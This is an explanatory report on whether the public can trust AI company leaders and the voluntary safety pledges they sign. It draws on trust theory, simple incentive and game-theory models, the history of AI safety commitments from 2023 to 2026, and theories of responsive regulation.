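# Public trust in AI leaders and the credibility of voluntary safety commitments

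## What a voluntary safety pledge is and when it is credible

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company to do something that no law requires. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have made many such promises about safety. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect the models from theft, and in some cases to withhold a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough. The latest large pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026 and which President Donald Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

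Courts won't enforce a pledge that is only morally binding, so people judge its credibility in other ways. Some consider whether the executives who made it tend to keep their word. Others think the executives' character is irrelevant, and that a pledge is credible only if someone checks compliance and the company is penalized for breaking it. Many in the industry believe that companies can regulate themselves and will earn the public's trust by doing it well. Each position combines a claim about what the public believes with a claim about what companies do, and one claim can be true when the other is false.

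### Pledges, self-regulation and mandatory rules

The best-known early AI pledge is the set of eight commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, uses the word "commit" throughout but includes no deadlines, no inspector, and no consequence for a company that falls short.

Self-regulation is a wider term for arrangements in which firms, alone or through an industry body, set and police their own rules. The AI example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work out shared safety practices. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how governments might regulate frontier AI, classes both the companies' voluntary commitments and their coordination through bodies like the Forum as self-regulation. Policing is an important part of the definition because an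 industry body can write rules for its members without ever checking on them, and its scheme then amounts to a pledge that several companies have made together.

A mandatory rule is a legal duty that a public body enforces with penalties. The law firm Pillsbury lists New York and California among the American states that have passed laws regulating frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

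The same act can fall under any of these headings. Companies voluntarily published safety frameworks in 2024, and doing so will soon be a legal duty in New York. The headings also overlap a little. In the European Union, consumer law can treat a company as misleading its customers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. This rule doesn't cover vague promises, which gives cautious companies a reason to prefer them.

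### Belief, conduct and trust

Credibility is how strongly an audience believes that a company will keep its pledge, and compliance is whether the company keeps it. An opinion poll can measure credibility but not compliance. An inspector with access to the company's test records can check compliance, but those records don't show whether the audience believes the pledge.

People can believe a pledge that its maker later breaks. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of the investors who placed their savings with Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose fund was a fraud. They trusted too much, and O'Neill concludes that more trust is a poor aim in itself. She would rather people trusted only the trustworthy.

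Wrongly distrusting a company's pledge is harder to detect than wrongly trusting it. If a company keeps its word by testing a model properly and repairing a fault it finds, outsiders who assumed it would cut corners will probably never learn that they were wrong.

What, then, do people judge when they decide whether to trust? An influential answer comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The condition about monitoring is important for AI pledges, since outsiders see very little of what happens inside a laboratory. Mayer and colleagues held that the judgement behind trust has three parts:

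- Ability is competence in a particular domain. A manager may trust an analyst with a technical report and still not send that analyst to an important customer. In the same way, skill at building AI models is no proof of skill at containing them.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the belief that the other party holds to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Both halves of that are necessary. A firm that put profit above everything, and did so with perfect consistency, would have no integrity in the eyes of someone who rejects the principle.

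Keeping promises is mainly a matter of integrity. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, a meta-analysis of 132 samples, list "promise fulfillment" among the synonyms for integrity. They also distinguish ability, which is whether someone can do a thing, from character, which is whether they will. A safety pledge can fail for lack of either. A company may drop its tests to beat a rival to market, or it may run every test it promised and miss the danger because nobody knew how to find it.

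Mayer and colleagues argued that a perceived lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. They also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the person trusting can learn about the other's record from third parties but has had few dealings from which to judge their benevolence. Their model describes two people inside an organisation, such as a mentor and a protégé, and applying it to the public and the head of an AI company is a stretch. If it does apply, most of the public never gets past the early stage, because people know these executives through news reports and public statements, which offer more evidence of their integrity than of their benevolence. The model also accounts for temperament. Some people trust much more readily than others, and Mayer and colleagues expected this to matter before any information about the other party is available,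 so two readers of the same news may start with quite different levels of trust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person trusted. Someone can have good evidence for trusting a person who is in fact untrustworthy, in which case the trust was justified but misplaced. Management scholars who measure "trustworthiness" usually ask colleagues or subordinates for their impressions, so they are measuring how trustworthy a person seems.

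Philosophers disagree about whether the motive behind reliable conduct matters. On Russell Hardin's account, trustworthy people treat the interests of those who trust them as part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. Annette Baier set a stricter condition, that the trustworthy person acts out of goodwill. If a company keeps its safety promises purely because it fears losing customers, Hardin could call it trustworthy, but Baier would call it only reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection to Hardin is the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He serves the interests they can see him serving but ignores one they would certainly raise if they knew about the daydreams. A company that cares only about its reputation has the same weakness, because it need only behave well where outsiders can see.

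### A simple model

A small model helps to keep these things apart. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented: they show how the parts fit together and estimate nothing about any real company. Suppose a company has made a pledge and now finds it expensive to keep. It keeps the pledge if

c ≤ v + p(F + R)

where

- c is the cost of keeping the pledge, for example the revenue it loses by delaying a release;
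- v is the value that its leaders place on keeping it, even if nobody would ever know;
- p is the chance that somebody detects a breach;
- F is the formal penalty, such as a fine;
- R is the goodwill the company loses when a breach comes to light.

F and R are inside the bracket because the company incurs them only if someone catches it breaking the pledge. The leaders' own scruples are outside because they apply whether or not the company is caught. The model assumes the company is able to keep its pledge and covers only whether it is willing to.

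Outsiders cannot observe v. For simplicity, suppose leaders are either insincere, with v = 0, or sincere, with v = 70. Let q be the probability an observer assigns to the leaders being sincere.

For a purely voluntary pledge with c = 100, p = 0.5, F = 0 and R = 80, the expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × (0 + 80) = 40. An insincere leader breaks the pledge because 40 is less than 100. A sincere leader, with v = 70, keeps it because 70 + 40 = 110, which is more than 100. An observer who knows all of these numbers except v therefore expects the pledge to be kept with probability q, the probability they assign to the leader being sincere.

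If a penalty of F = 150 is added and everything else stays the same, the expected loss from breaking the pledge becomes 0.5 × (150 + 80) = 115. This is more than 100, so even a leader with no scruples keeps the pledge. Belief in the pledge no longer depends on q, and an observer who thinks the leaders are unscrupulous can still rely on them. Mayer and colleagues made the general point that people can cooperate without trust if an outside mechanism will punish deceit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related point that a guarantee would remove the need for trust.

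With the other numbers unchanged, however, F must reach 120 before the insincere leader keeps the pledge. A fine of 50 raises the expected loss only to 65, which is too little to change the decision, so a rule can be legally mandatory without making compliance more believable. Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a penalty of 150 brings an expected loss of only 92, and the insincere leader breaks the pledge again. Perfect detection with no penalty is not enough either, because the certain loss of 80 in goodwill is still smaller than the cost of 100. It would be enough for a company with more than 100 in goodwill at stake.

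A sincere leader may also break the pledge. If competition raises the cost of keeping it from 100 to 120, that cost exceeds the sincere leader's 110, and in the voluntary case both kinds of leader break it. An observer who understood this would stop believing in the pledge without changing their opinion of anybody's character. This seems to me the most neglected possibility in arguments about whether AI executives mean what they say.

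A scandal works on q. Suppose an observer starts at q = 0.5, and a newspaper then reports that the company concealed a safety incident. Suppose also that such a report has a probability of 0.4 if the leaders are insincere and 0.1 if they are sincere, since honest companies have embarrassing episodes as well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

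q after the scandal = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

A scandal lowers q because it is four times as likely under insincere leaders as under sincere ones. A scandal that was equally likely under both would leave q at 0.5, however shocking it was. With these figures, a period without scandal changes q less than a scandal does. Its probability is 0.9 under sincere leaders and 0.6 under insincere ones, so it raises q from 0.5 only to 0.6. After one scandal, the company needs four consecutive quiet periods before the observer thinks it is more likely to be sincere than not.

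The scandal cuts belief in the voluntary pledge from 0.5 to 0.2, but it does not change belief in the pledge when the penalty of 150 is in place. The scandal does not change the leaders themselves in either case, so if they are sincere, they will still keep the voluntary pledge even though most observers now doubt it.

Distrust could still affect conduct through R, because a company with a damaged reputation has less left to lose. If R falls from 80 to 40, the expected loss in the voluntary case drops to 20, the sincere leader's total comes to 90, and the pledge fails. But journalists and officials may also watch a disgraced company more closely, which would raise p. The model does not determine which effect is larger.

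### AI pledges from July 2023 to June 2026

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced the first major set of AI safety pledges. AGORA's archived copy of the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would give users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. Finally, they would research harms to society and work on problems such as cancer and climate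 change.

Two clauses narrowed the commitments. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the company's best existing model. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same ground, and the administration said at the time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

They also differ considerably in how easily anyone could catch a breach. An outsider can see whether a company has published a report on a new model. It is much harder to say what would break the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", so p is close to zero there whatever the company does. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) nonetheless tries to score the signatories' conduct.

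Meanwhile, the companies began writing their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three aim to name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then need.

The Seoul summit turned this practice into a shared pledge. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond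 which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. By 7 February 2025, the UK government (2024) had added more organisations to its page for the commitments.

On paper, the promise to stop is far stronger than anything in the 2023 list. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government and others where possible, and decides whether it has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach later, as long as they publish their reasons. A company under pressure can therefore rewrite the pledge instead of breaking it, an option the model above leaves out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the White House and Seoul pledges alongside the three company frameworks. It finds that under all of them the laboratories define safety,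 judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results, and no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a model.

The next step, two years later, concerned government access. In early May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such reviews. The framework covers models whose cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities pass a threshold the agencies set in a classified process. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". Press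 accounts, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, described the window as running up to public release, which may come later than release to partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) cited Politico's judgement that the cut was a victory for the industry.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its next section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, who risk prison under existing criminal laws. But a developer that declines the review faces no penalty under the order, and as Michigan Public noted, any binding regulation would have to come from Congress.

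## The view that an unenforced pledge is only as good as its maker

The people who run a company decide almost everything about an unenforced pledge, including what it requires, how much outsiders learn, whether to amend it and whether staff take it seriously. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether an executive is honest before asking what the pledge says, because a dishonest executive can get around almost any wording. The argument is mainly about compliance, but it also implies, as in the earlier model, that observers should believe a pledge about as much as they believe its maker.

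### What leaders control

The White House accord shows how much interpretation a pledge can require. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team should make sure that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed.

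In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who helped negotiate binding security agreements with companies, pointed out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Any government lawyer would strike out both words, he wrote, because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. The accord also says that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is firmer, but that sentence gives no date or standard.

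Somebody has to decide how much monitoring is enough, which auditor counts as independent and when a problem counts as fixed. The 2023 White House commitments left similar gaps. In the text that AGORA archives, companies promised security testing "in part by independent experts", which could mean half the testing or one afternoon of it. A leader who wants to keep such a promise will ask what the public took it to mean, while one who doesn't will look for the least demanding reading, and both can say afterwards that they kept their word.

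Leaders also control much of what outsiders, and sometimes their own directors, can see. Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member from 2021 to 2023, said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024). OpenAI also used exit agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. Fortune (2024) reported that one safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his shares to avoid being bound. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so but should have.

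Government involvement doesn't necessarily give outsiders more information. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it is cooperating has met the terms.

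A leader who finds a pledge inconvenient may be able to rewrite it, as the Seoul commitments expressly allow. OpenAI has changed even its own legal form, which is much harder to change than a safety framework posted on a company's website. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, writing in Fortune (2026), described how OpenAI began as a non-profit, added a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, and then converted to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its leaders presented each form as a guarantee that the mission would take priority over profit, and in his view each failed under the pressure to raise the capital the company needed.

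The last part of the argument is that engineers learn from their superiors' conduct whether anyone wants safety work done well. They do most of that work, well below the chief executive, and outsiders will rarely notice if they do it badly. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had approved skipping a safety review for one model. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's GPT-3 project before he co-founded Anthropic. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI's leaders made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, and that he left because he no longer believed they were sincere.

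Most of these examples come from one company, and several come from people who fell out with its chief executive. They are good evidence that leaders have a great deal of discretion, but much weaker evidence about how often leaders in general abuse it.

### Hardin's account of trust

The philosophical basis for worrying about executives' motives is Russell Hardin's account of trust, in which trustworthy people look after the interests of those who trust them to keep the relationship going. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest" in a passage of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) reproduced by the records-research project InterPARES Trust. Trusting someone means believing that they have this reason to look after the truster's interests in the matter at hand.

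A person can believe that a company has enough reason to be reliable on one matter but not on another. A customer might think OpenAI has good reason to keep ChatGPT running, since they would otherwise leave, but doubt that it has enough reason to hold back a profitable model that might help someone make a weapon.

Private gain weakens the second kind of reason without removing it. Suppose an executive owns a large stake in the company, and an early release would raise its value. The executive may still want the public's goodwill, but that goodwill now has to outweigh a larger sum. Gain may also change which relationships matter to the executive. Investors can withdraw their money within weeks, but the people a dangerous model would harm may never have been customers, and so have no relationship with the company to end. On Hardin's terms, an observer who learns that a leader stands to make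 a fortune has reason to trust that leader less, even if the leader has never lied.

Hardin's account gives the character view less support than it first seems to. In the model given earlier, the motive he describes belongs with the goodwill a company fears losing, whereas the character view depends on leaders who would keep a promise that nobody could check. Laurence Becker objected that trust of Hardin's kind is indistinguishable from knowledge and power, an argument Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, considers a serious over-simplification. Even so, someone who relies on an executive only because betrayal would be expensive is mostly making a prediction about financial incentives.

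Hardin (2004) limited how far personal trust could reach. In a small, close society, he argued, moral commitment and fear of sanctions encourage the same behavior because everyone knows who has cheated. In a society too large for that, relationships with people we don't know well probably need some regulation, without which free riding can undercut cooperation. The relationship between the head of an AI company and the public is far from that of a small, close society. By Hardin's reasoning, the public has good reason to doubt a pledge when private gain is at stake, and little reason to rely on one because a leader seems good.

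### Toner, McCauley and the case against OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI's founders held a version of this view. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, they thought the technology so dangerous that the chief executive had to be a person of uncommon integrity. They also wanted an unusual structure, a non-profit whose board had to put humanity's safety above the company's survival. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation also described memos in which colleagues, including Amodei and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, accused Altman of deception.

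Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had made the best-known public case two years earlier, after helping to remove Altman in November 2023. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, published in *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about the company's experiment in governing itself. They argued that if any company could have done it, OpenAI could. They blamed the experiment's failure partly on Altman, whose "long-standing patterns of behaviour" they believed had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols. Senior managers had told the board that he was creating "a toxic culture of lying".

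Toner and McCauley argued in the essay that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called on governments to regulate, though people sometimes cite the essay for the narrower argument that OpenAI had the wrong man in charge. They attributed the failure of OpenAI's safeguards to Altman's conduct, and they expected profit incentives to cause similar failures at other companies. If one determined executive could weaken a board that existed to restrain him, a pledge with no such board behind it depends on the executive even more.

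OpenAI's new board denied the accusations against Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. A law firm's review had already concluded that the company did not need to fire him. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the firm's report even with its own staff. Outsiders therefore have to decide which group of directors to believe without seeing a report that might help them.

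The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman led to a broader version of this view. Field (2026), in *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people*, concluded from three weeks of testimony that almost nobody involved seemed worth trusting. Musk came out of it no better than Altman. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk's wish to beat Google had led him to take an "obviously unsafe and reckless" approach. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle which man was telling the truth. The testimony is also a biased sample, because each side's lawyers looked for the worst things anyone had said about the other, but it came from people who had worked with these executives for years and were under oath.

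### Amodei's case for candour

If people's belief in a pledge depends on their belief in its maker, executives have a reason to try to become more believable. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued for candour in a long post on X in August 2026, answering critics who blamed his warnings for the public's gloom about AI. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he thought the problem went back decades and that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to cheat them. He thought advertising would not fix this. Most people would see a promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, he wrote, but actually curing cancer would work.

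Amodei proposed being honest about risk while the industry has yet to show results. He claimed that for public credibility this is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring the risks or distracting people from them. He reasoned that people already sense the dangers are real, so an executive who plays them down looks either ignorant or dishonest. He also conceded, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, his own included, is that they have not yet delivered on their large promises.

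Amodei's claim is cautious, and he offered it as a judgement, without measurements. It also concerns only what people believe. An executive can warn the world about AI in general without disclosing that the company skipped a test last month, and it is the disclosure that would help people judge a pledge. A company may also lose little by issuing warnings. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list whatever could go wrong. Amodei doesn't ask the public to rely on honesty alone, and in the same post he supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

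### Successors and competitors

One weakness of the character view is that leaders leave. The leaders who personally signed the accord include Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, although Altman is its chief executive. Anyone who takes over one of these companies will inherit a promise they did not make, worded loosely enough to interpret differently.

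Directors can find it just as difficult to remove a leader they distrust as to keep one they trust. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it on a Friday. By Monday, as Gadinis tells it, Microsoft and 700 employees had reversed the decision, and Altman was back within about five days. Gadinis concluded that good intentions "are not a governance structure". Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (November 2023), had already taken the episode as proof that only government regulation could slow the technology down.

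The other difficulty is competition. Martin argues that even if leaders sincerely believe their companies should slow down to work on safety, whether the companies do so will depend on whether safety failures hurt them more than falling behind would. He cites Anthropic's 2025 figures, an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, as a sign of how little room even a safety-minded company has to slow down.

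Business partners can have the same effect. Field describes a March 2015 email in which Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to sign a letter calling for a federal agency for AI safety. Nadella thought that executives should ask for research funding instead of oversight. Altman may have been sincere when he proposed the agency, but after this one refusal he promptly agreed to change the letter and drop the proposal.

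Defenders of the character view can reply that both facts make the choice of leader more important. Almost anyone will keep a pledge when safety costs little. When competition raises the cost, the pledge survives only if the leader will accept a loss that most executives would avoid. And if a successor can undo a leader's work, the choice of successor matters too. This reply is only partly right. In the earlier model, which uses invented figures, a sincere leader and an insincere one behave differently only when the cost of keeping the pledge is between 40 and 110. A company in a fierce enough race may therefore get no benefit from a better leader.

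Amodei has argued that good leaders can change the race. In June 2026, an interviewer on Bloomberg's *The Circuit* asked him how the public could expect rivals to cooperate on existential risk when he and Altman would not hold hands on a stage. He answered that some players are more trustworthy than others, and that the trustworthy ones should band together and leave the rest with little choice but to adopt the same standards (*The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*, 2026). He did not explain what would force the others to comply, or who decides which companies are trustworthy. Adopting a standard on paper is easy. Three months later, six rivals signed the same accord, which Amodei called only "a start".

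Another problem with relying on the choice of leader is that the public doesn't make it. Directors, investors and employees do, and in 2023 the investors and employees of OpenAI overruled the directors. The public is also poorly placed to judge the candidates. Executives' character matters in large part because they control information, and that control also hides their character from outsiders. Even the people with the closest view of Altman reached opposite conclusions about him, so people who know him only from interviews and news reports have little reason to be confident either way.

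## The view that checks and penalties matter more than character

If outsiders can't tell whether an executive is honest, a pledge that depends on honesty gives them little reason for confidence. On the opposing view, they shouldn't have to judge executives at all. Someone checks whether the company kept its promises, and the company is penalized if it didn't. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of *Responsive Regulation*, find an early version of this view in the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. He thought lawmakers should plan for the "bad man" who will evade the law if he can, rather than the good man who looks to it for guidance.

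Some chemical companies reasoned similarly after the public stopped believing them. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a study of the industry's safety scheme, reports that the industry's rating for public acceptability fell to 25 percent in a 1990 American poll, and only tobacco companies did worse. One supporter of the scheme summed up its message as "Don't trust us, track us".

In the earlier model, a large enough penalty made a pledge believable even to someone who thought the company's leaders were unscrupulous. Admiration for a leader isn't enough to make a pledge safe, because the leader may not be free to act on good intentions. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argued that managers who put the public ahead of profit will probably either be removed by unhappy shareholders or cause their companies to fail against competitors.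 He made an exception for closely held private companies whose owners accept lower returns. He reasoned from how capital markets work and didn't measure how often such managers fail. His exception may soon cover fewer AI companies. Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the industry's most outspoken on safety, prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026.

### Adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding

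Companies often make pledges together because they share a reputation. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they blame them all. Lenox notes that after the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, other chemical companies' shares fell too. A joint scheme is meant to protect the shared reputation, but if nobody polices the scheme, companies can exploit it in several ways.

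Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join a voluntary program for the badge. Suppose membership costs 2. A careful company gains only 1 from the badge, because people already think well of it. A careless company expects lawsuits and gains 5, because it can tell a court that it followed accepted industry practice. Only the careless company joins, so the badge is a sign of carelessness to anyone who understands these incentives.

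Moral hazard can affect even companies that join in good faith. A member with 20 people testing its models might cut the team to 10 because the badge now shields it from some of the blame for an accident. If other members do the same, 10 testers soon becomes normal practice, which each of them can cite in its own defence. Lenox and Andrew King reported signs of both problems in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme.

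Free riding means benefiting from a scheme's good name without doing the work. If five AI companies pay for outside audits, Congress may be reassured and drop a bill to regulate the industry. A sixth company that paid for no audits would then escape the bill too, whether it had stayed out of the scheme or signed up and done nothing.

Members could in principle punish each other. Lenox recounts that in some New England fishing communities, lobstermen cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished. But companies can't destroy a rival's property, and American antitrust law prevents them from jointly boycotting a competitor. Fines levied by a trade body would probably worry antitrust regulators too. A member that dislikes its punishment can also leave.

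### Why two companies may break a pledge both want kept

Competition can lead two companies to break a pledge even when neither is trying to exploit it. Suppose companies A and B have each promised to spend three months testing every new model before release. The table gives their profits in invented units.

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | A 60, B 60 | A 20, B 80 |
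| **A breaks the pledge** | A 80, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each pledged not to release a model early. If B keeps the pledge, A earns 60 by keeping it too and 80 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A earns 20 by keeping it and 40 by breaking it. A therefore earns 20 more by breaking the pledge whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both break it and earn 40, although both would have earned 60 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust between the two chief executives doesn't help, because A gains from breaking the pledge even if it is certain that B will keep it.

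Now suppose each company faces a 50 percent chance of a fine of 60 if it breaks the pledge, an expected loss of 30. If B keeps the pledge, A gets 60 by keeping it and 50 by releasing early. If B breaks it, A gets 20 by keeping it and 10 by releasing early. Both companies therefore keep the pledge, whoever runs them. Any expected loss above 20 would have the same effect.

A good leader at one company doesn't achieve this. If A's chief executive values keeping a promise at 30 and B's doesn't care, A keeps the pledge and B breaks it. A then earns 20, the lowest profit in the table, and its shareholders may look for a new chief executive.

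The real payoffs are unknown and may favor restraint more than these do. If customers punished a company for releasing early while its rival was still testing, cutting the payoff from early release to 50, A would keep the pledge as long as it expected B to. The problem would then be uncertainty about the rival, and an audit showing each company what the other was doing might be enough without a fine. AI companies do sometimes hold back without a legal duty. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

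### Responsive regulation

The table also shows the pledge as a single decision, but a regulator and a company usually deal with each other for years. The political scientist John Scholz modelled such dealings with the example of a factory that emits sulphur. If the agency is flexible about the letter of the rules and the factory cooperates, the factory removes 100 tons a year at a cost of $2 million. If the factory exploits the agency's flexibility, it removes only 50 tons and spends $1 million. If the agency exploits the factory's cooperation by demanding expensive equipment on top of what the factory has already done, the factory removes 125 tons at a cost of $4 million. If neither cooperates, the factory removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million.

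This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the agency and the factory deal with each other repeatedly, so the agency can use a strategy called tit-for-tat. It cooperates until the factory cheats, punishes it immediately, and cooperates again when the factory complies. The factory gains a little from cheating once but loses more in the years of hostility that follow.

Ayres and Braithwaite reached the same strategy from different evidence. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He found that the same people sometimes acted for profit and sometimes out of a sense of duty. Even where inspectors never took anyone to court, nursing homes quite often agreed to costly improvements because "it is the law" or because the inspector had persuaded them that residents would benefit. Inspectors who treated such people as crooks made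 them resentful and less cooperative.

Some people keep rules that nobody enforces, which counts against the harshest version of the view that only penalties matter. Penalties still seem necessary, however. Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control agency during the Second World War, concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible. His figures are a wartime official's estimate, and the proportions may be quite different among a handful of AI companies. If the pattern holds, penalties protect the willing majority from having to keep a promise while a rival profits from breaking it.

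Ayres and Braithwaite called their approach responsive regulation and pictured it as a pyramid. Most regulation happens at the base, through persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then escalates to a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic can rarely use it. For example, a television station knows that an agency that can only take it off the air will let most breaches pass.

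They also argued that regulators with the heaviest penalties would need to use them least. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* supports this with a study of 96 Australian agencies that found a group with enormous powers they almost never used. One was the Reserve Bank, which could take over private banks. But the study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, and Braithwaite offered the idea as a speculation to test.

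A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. A government first lets companies regulate themselves, and makes clear that it will impose stricter rules if they abuse the privilege. This threat gives companies a reason to make a voluntary scheme work, and gives an industry association a reason to discipline members whose conduct would bring new rules on everyone. It also helps explain why free riding doesn't always destroy such schemes. Lenox cites a model by Segerson and Dawson in which some companies keep participating despite the free riders, as long as membership costs them less than regulation would.

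The threat of regulation has to be believable, and in Washington it is currently weak. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. But on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to NPR. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described stubborn political resistance to the industry's own warnings. The accord therefore resembles the base of the pyramid without the layers above it, although some states have begun to legislate.

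### Liability and other ways to apply the view to AI

Critics of the accord have called for the checks it lacks. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's risks to Americans was "through robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions. He added that Americans bear the consequences of those decisions.

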